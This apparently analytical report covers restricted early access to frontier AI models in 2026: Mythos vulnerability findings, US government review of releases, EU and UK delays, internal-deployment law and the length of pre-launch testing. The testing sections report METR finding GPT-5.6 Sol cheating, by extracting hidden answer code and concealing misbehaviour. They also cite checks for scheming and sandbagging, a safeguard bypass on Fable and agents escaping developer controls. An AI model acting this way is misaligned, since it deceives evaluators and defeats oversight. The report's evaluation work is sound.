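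Companies can also benefit from Mythos without being vetted for it. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and runs on Mythos 5.2. These customers get reports from the restricted model but cannot give it arbitrary instructions, so Anthropic can share some of the model's defensive value with firms that would never have been Glasswing partners.

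### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, announced more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The report gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

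It gave a full breakdown only for Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms did most of the checking.

| Stage by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and high or critical | 1,094 |
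| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, a good rate for automated scanning, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had passed on some of these unchecked at the maintainers' request, so their severity was only the model's estimate. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* gives 97 fixes, probably because it counted flaws of every severity.

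Anthropic offered several explanations for the low number of fixes. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before disclosure. Anthropic had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. Maintainers, often volunteers, also had more reports than they could handle, so some asked Anthropic to slow down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) quotes Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, who told companies to spend five minutes on the announcement and then go back to their own patching schedules.

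Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked fishy, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic argues that details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the flaws secret, but publishing the total number of fixes made by partners would not show attackers where to look.

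Companies that own their code seem to fix it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was already public. The counts are not directly comparable, since the 2,100 includes less serious flaws, but they suggest that a shortage of people to make repairs limited progress more than a lack of access to the best model did.

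Anthropic published larger figures in October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches, which is about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixed one. Many findings were by then more than 90 days old, so counting too early could no longer explain most of the gap between flaws and patches. Incomplete reporting could still explain much of it. The data came from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, but the organisations that reported may not be typical of the rest.

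Even a perfect count of flaws would not show how much the restricted model had added, because partners who receive free credits and assign staff to look for flaws will find more with any competent model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI did not attribute the whole rise to the model, because spending on the search had jumped at the same time. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code, budget and staff.

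The available comparisons of Mythos Preview with other AI tools are inconclusive. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox and perhaps with more effort. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, after its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

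The evidence that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Anthropic gave both models flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had found. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain and may consist mainly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws is therefore plausible, but that claim doesn't settle whether the model was safe to release.

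If Mythos mainly improves exploitation, restricting the preview to keep it from attackers prevents more harm than a count of flaws suggests, and defenders outside the programme lost less than they might have feared, because public models could already find many of the same flaws.

It is also unclear how long a round of repairs protects anyone. Mozilla worked with Anthropic throughout the year, and one of its engineers said each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. Software that defenders have repaired with one model's help may still have many flaws that the next model can find.

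The 63 days was short, since shipping and installing a patch takes more than four months by the estimates discussed earlier. Organisations that joined on 2 June had at most a week before Fable 5 came out. But Fable 5 did not give attackers the hacking ability, so the head start in cybersecurity continued after 9 June. It ends when someone reliably bypasses the classifiers or an equally capable model becomes available without them. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Whether the preview worked depends on how many fixes users have installed by then.

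### Restricted models at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also keeps its strongest hacking tools for approved users, but under separate model names. Arora reports that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for partner testing by 3 June. GPT-Rosalind is its restricted model for biology. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes as able to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber on hacking, and Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, on most other work. It is unclear from the names whether GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same weights, as Mythos and Fable do.

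OpenAI rolled out Astra much faster than Anthropic rolled out the Mythos class. It began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get the model over the following days. It did this even though Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Like Anthropic, OpenAI released the general abilities and withheld the most dangerous ones, but it had its safeguards ready at the start and did not need a two-month preview to develop them.

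Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. The table below covers access for customers and partners but not evaluators.

| Model | First outside access (2026) | General availability (2026) | Days between | What remained withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never planned; the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June | 63, to Fable 5 | The model itself |
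| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown, but before 9 June | 9 June | Unknown | Hacking, most biology and chemistry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | 1 September | Unknown | High-risk hacking, most biology research |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown, but before 9 November | 9 November | Unknown | High-risk hacking, most biology research |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Unknown; introduced for partner testing by 3 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
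| GPT-Rosalind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Unknown; planned for the following days | Unknown | Advanced hacking |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown; announced on 30 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first row has a measured interval, because Anthropic publicly announced the start of that preview. Other early access began without an announcement. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines before the model's launch, but Anthropic did not say when that use began. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 "for some time" before its release on 9 November. That same day, the start-up Physical Superintelligence published a mathematical proof it had produced with an unreleased Anthropic model,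 and Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable 5.2.

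## What government records show about who gets early access

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners itself. By June 2026, the US government was influencing such decisions. That month, the government's actions led Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its own. The government published the executive order that set out its new role, but not the rules it uses to review models, so most of the detail comes from the companies and the press.

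### The order of 2 June

Officials were already testing models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft, and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further because it gave officials a part in choosing early customers. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to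 it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

Under the order's text, the review period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and the Federation of American Scientists reads it the same way. Several news reports, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, instead described it as up to 30 days before public release. Any restricted preview would add to the public's wait, and the order doesn't limit how long a preview can last. If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a preview as long as the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the public would wait 93 days from the start of the review.

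Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* presents the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. It reports that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, had a 90-day window. The order also addresses a complaint that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in Glasswing than large technology firms were. Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

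Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in such decisions against companies it was in conflict with. It was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had sued after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

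Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* helps explain why a Commerce Department directive banning some users affected all of them. The law firm says that a foreign employee's use of a controlled model inside the United States can count as an export. Checking who logs in is not enough, because a company's software may send requests on that employee's behalf. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each such request. The firm describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

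The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

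Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

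This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, but some outside experts agreed with the company. The Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, published in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos works for an AI security company and may have his own reasons to oppose such restrictions, but the report also describes a broad group of experts who criticised the government.

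David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the alarm on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and told officials, in effect, that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the claim about the model's abilities was partly true. His account explains why officials were worried about Mythos, but it doesn't show that the bypass gave Fable's users anything new. To show that, the government would need to demonstrate a harmful task that Fable could do with the bypass and other public models could not.

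*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the shutdown lasted 19 days and puts the models' return at about 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown. Lasting public access to a model comparable to Mythos Preview therefore came about 85 days after Mythos Preview was announced, rather than 63. The shutdown was aimed at attackers, but it also cut off trusted partners who were using Mythos 5 for defense.

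### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI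 releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) also describes individual approval. Individual approval seems more likely, although the press reports may share a source. OpenAI did not name the partners at launch.

OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons, saying the model was a large step up in capability and might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. However, it considered the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. Altman had planned to release the model openly, so the schedule probably changed because of the government's request. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

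On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it publicly the next day, after a 13-day preview. By the estimates discussed earlier, a defender needs about 10 weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch, so the preview gave defenders little head start. It may have been more useful to officials who wanted time to examine the model.

### Which steps had legal force

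Only the directive legally compelled a company to restrict a model. Trump's order instructs federal agencies, and it expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licensing or permitting system. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute.

| Date (2026) | Event | Legally binding on the developer? |
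|---|---|---|
| May | Companies sign or renegotiate testing agreements with CAISI | No, participation is voluntary |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | No, it directs federal agencies |
| 12 June | Government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, under export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | No, the government made a request |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 publicly after a green light | No, the order requires no approval |
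| By 3 August | Administration finishes the review framework | No, participation is voluntary |

Critics on the left and right doubted that companies were free to refuse. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The argument is that OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's model offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* adds that a developer that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

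The timing supports this argument, but OpenAI also wanted a good relationship with officials and already shared models with CAISI, so it might have agreed to a two-week delay without the threat. A case in which a developer refused a request and released its model anyway would be a better test. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review.

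### What became of the review framework

The administration finished the framework roughly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official did not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

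A month later, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework's publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The administration had shown the rules to large companies but largely left out open-source developers. Large companies could therefore plan their next releases around rules that smaller competitors had not seen.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is unclear whether the administration published any of it in the following weeks.

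US officials met on 3 December to discuss a separate voluntary agreement, the White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted. Each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for internal controls. These commitments could improve the supervision of unreleased models, but they do not determine who gets early access.

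The government reviewed at least one later model, GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed the review and said OpenAI had taken part voluntarily. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the launch began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers. Neither report gives the length of the review or says whether officials asked OpenAI to start with those customers. It is also unclear whether the government reviewed Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2 under the framework. Officials still had a role in choosing some users in October, when Anthropic required a joint review with the government for access to its least restricted tier.

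De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 in early August and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She accepts that the technical tests should be secret but argues that the rules need not be. US export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's testing methods classified. She suggests a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what the results were.

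Such figures would matter more now because the public has lost another source of information. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased models.

### Delays in the EU and the UK

Where people live also affects when they get a model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how often companies released models later in Europe than in the United States. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release.

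| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that companies delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| The same share for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model on the ECI | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

The percentages combine short delays, long delays and models that never arrived, so they do not measure how long a typical European user waited. The 71-day delay was for the web application of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. European developers could use the model through the API on the same day as Americans, so a company with programmers had access more than two months before someone who needed the website.

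The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had mainly non-regulatory causes, including shortages of computing power, limited language support and products that were not ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially as it applied to training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models.

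The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. Figueiredo (2026) emphasises this contrast between data protection law and the AI Act in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable.

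The study's counts are probably more reliable than the causes. A release date is usually easy to check, but a company may say little about why it held a model back, and it may find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit the product was not ready. The study has not gone through formal peer review. Its 11% figure is a share of all releases, so a minor model counts as much as the best one available.

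Delays became less common. The researchers found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. But they found several models that companies gave only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind. They concluded that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

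On 1 June, the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Eleven days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, urging European policymakers to consider delays when they write AI rules, but changing those rules would not have prevented the US ban.

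### Laws on models that companies use only internally

Most legal duties begin when a developer gives a model to someone else. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments disagree on key definitions and scope, and for unreleased models these details determine what a company has to disclose.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted preview for customers therefore counts as deployment, but a test by outside evaluators does not. At deployment, the developer must publish a report on the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

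These large developers must also publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the state can keep them from the public.

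The summaries cover only risks of extreme harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. SB 53 does not require a company to announce that an internal model exists, publish its test scores or list its users. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, but a theft of model weights, even those of an unreleased model, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

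New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach. Developers must publish a framework that covers internal use, and the act appears to leave the same information about unreleased models private. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

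The EU's AI Act can give officials earlier notice. Its threshold for models that may pose systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, so the Commission can learn about a model while it is still in training. De Mooy says the advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can predict before training whether a model will cross it. But further training can change what a model can do while adding little to the total computation.

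The Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, also exclude a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps staff with research would probably fall outside the rules, but the case is less clear if the provider's public products depend on the model.

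The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Signatories assess risks during development and normally send the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time they place a model on the market. The public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A preview limited to American customers would presumably not count as placing a model on the EU market, so the report might not be due until later.

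| Rules | What officials learn about an internal model | What can remain undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, some incidents | The model's name, scores and users; thefts that injure nobody |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice of a large model intended for the EU market, sometimes during training | Models used purely for internal work; most details from the public |

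Some lawyers want these duties to go further. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. He called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

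## What outside testers see before launch, and for how long

Before public release, developers give access to their models not only to officials but also to research groups, customers and people paid to attack the models. Most of the documented tests lasted between three days and three weeks, and the testers often needed the developer's permission to publish what they found.

### Who tests a model, and what they look for

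Independent evaluators use their own methods to test what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. METR, a nonprofit, gives models software tasks and estimates how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. SecureBio tests models on biology and biosecurity. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer.

These groups may depend on the developer for money as well as access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its assessors, directly or in model credits, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

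Some assessors review the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed parts of the process on their advice.

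Government institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models before release. CAISI has reportedly been ordered not to publish its assessments, so the public may now hear about its results only from the developer.

Hired red-teamers attack a model's safeguards and tell the developer where the safeguards fail. OpenAI separates this from expert probing, in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version that answered any request, and they judged how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

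Customers mainly want to know whether a model is useful. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it published comments from companies that had already tried it. Help Net Security cites an unnamed security firm that said every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Such trials use real work, which benchmarks imitate poorly. But the developer chooses which comments to publish, and readers don't know how many bugs the firm counted or how hard it tried with the other models. The dates of the trial are also unknown, as are those of Stripe's early use of Fable 5.

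### What testers get, and what they sign

The developer invites a tester, agrees with them on what to test, and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. It then chooses the checkpoint and the form of access. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release, and gives deeper access when it decides the evaluation requires it.

A tester who uses the ordinary interface gets the same refusals as a customer. This is the right way to measure what the public will be able to do, but it can hide abilities that an attacker could reach by getting past the safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions both with and without safeguards. It let several other groups read the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, where testers can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Where needed, OpenAI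 also agrees not to keep testers' data, so they can use private test questions without giving them away.

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its main measurement failed. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and written answers to questions about risk. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

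METR's estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 could handle depended on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research, based partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which the company had shared.

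The contracts give OpenAI a lot of control over publication. The excerpts OpenAI has published define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own findings and the terms of the agreement. Assessors must submit any paper for written approval. The definition of an unreleased model covers individual snapshots, so findings from an early checkpoint can stay confidential after the finished model goes on sale. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

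OpenAI seems to have used this control lightly with METR. Sato, who took part in METR's work on GPT-5, said the material removed from METR's public report included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. METR also did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's review, which METR understood to be a check for confidential information.

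But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Its reports on these models were also fairly reassuring, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if an evaluator wanted to publish something damaging.

### Documented access periods

Developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the periods given in system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it and advises readers to check the original sources. METR confirms in its own report that it got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. The table relies on miclchen's list for the other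 periods. Its last column counts weekdays and ignores public holidays.

| Model and release | Tester | Documented period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
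| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | 20 of access, about 15 of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
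| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design | Unknown | Unknown |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would agree if the system card counted working days.

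Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluators' standard, states that the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially new systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators partly set that benchmark for themselves.

In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 reaches 20 days, and METR's work on the model took about 15. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures do not by themselves show that a developer broke the Code, because the first four models came out before the Code existed and a minor upgrade may need less testing. The table also leaves out every test of undisclosed length, so the typical period could be longer or shorter.

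Red-teamers sometimes get more time. OpenAI's red-teamers started testing GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. OpenAI did not say how long each tester had access, and some may have had much less time before the launch. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is not fully independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

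### Less time than the dates suggest

A week of access gives testers at most five working days, and they need some of that time to connect the model to their software and fix whatever breaks. They also have to report before the launch for the developer to act on the results by then. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. Its evaluation of o1-preview ended three days before that model's launch. Anthropic said the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround".

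Developers can give testers more time by providing the model earlier, but the testers may then not have the version that is released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later training can add abilities or change how a model behaves, and the developer may still be working on the safeguards. GPT-4o's red-teamers used snapshots at different stages of training and safeguard development, so a weakness they found in March could have disappeared by May, or a new one could have appeared.

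Testing the final checkpoint avoids this problem but leaves little time before launch. A reasonable compromise would be to run the slow experiments on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final version. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 but had only eight days for both.

Short access can also prevent an assessment. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than the dates imply.

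Apollo's decision was not a finding that the model was safe or unsafe. Anthropic disclosed the decision and the reason for it in the system card. If the card had only listed Apollo as an outside tester, readers could easily have assumed the model had passed.

### What the public can read before launch

The public usually gets the testers' findings on the same day as the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each dated the day the model launched. System cards, which summarise other outside tests, also generally appear at launch. By then, the developer has decided to release the model, so outsiders can use the reports to judge that decision but not to influence it.

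GPT-5.6 Sol was different because OpenAI announced it before making it generally available. METR published its report on the first day of the 13-day preview, so people who could not yet use the model could read an outside assessment of it. METR reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, that METR did not think it could fully automate AI research, and that METR distrusted its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete.

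The public may not know that an unannounced model is being tested. If an evaluator finds a serious danger in it, a confidentiality agreement like OpenAI's can stop the evaluator from warning anyone outside the company. The public then has to trust the developer to fix the problem or delay the release. Reports published afterwards can show what an evaluator tested and what access it had, but they seldom show whether the findings changed the launch.

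### The pledges of September 2026

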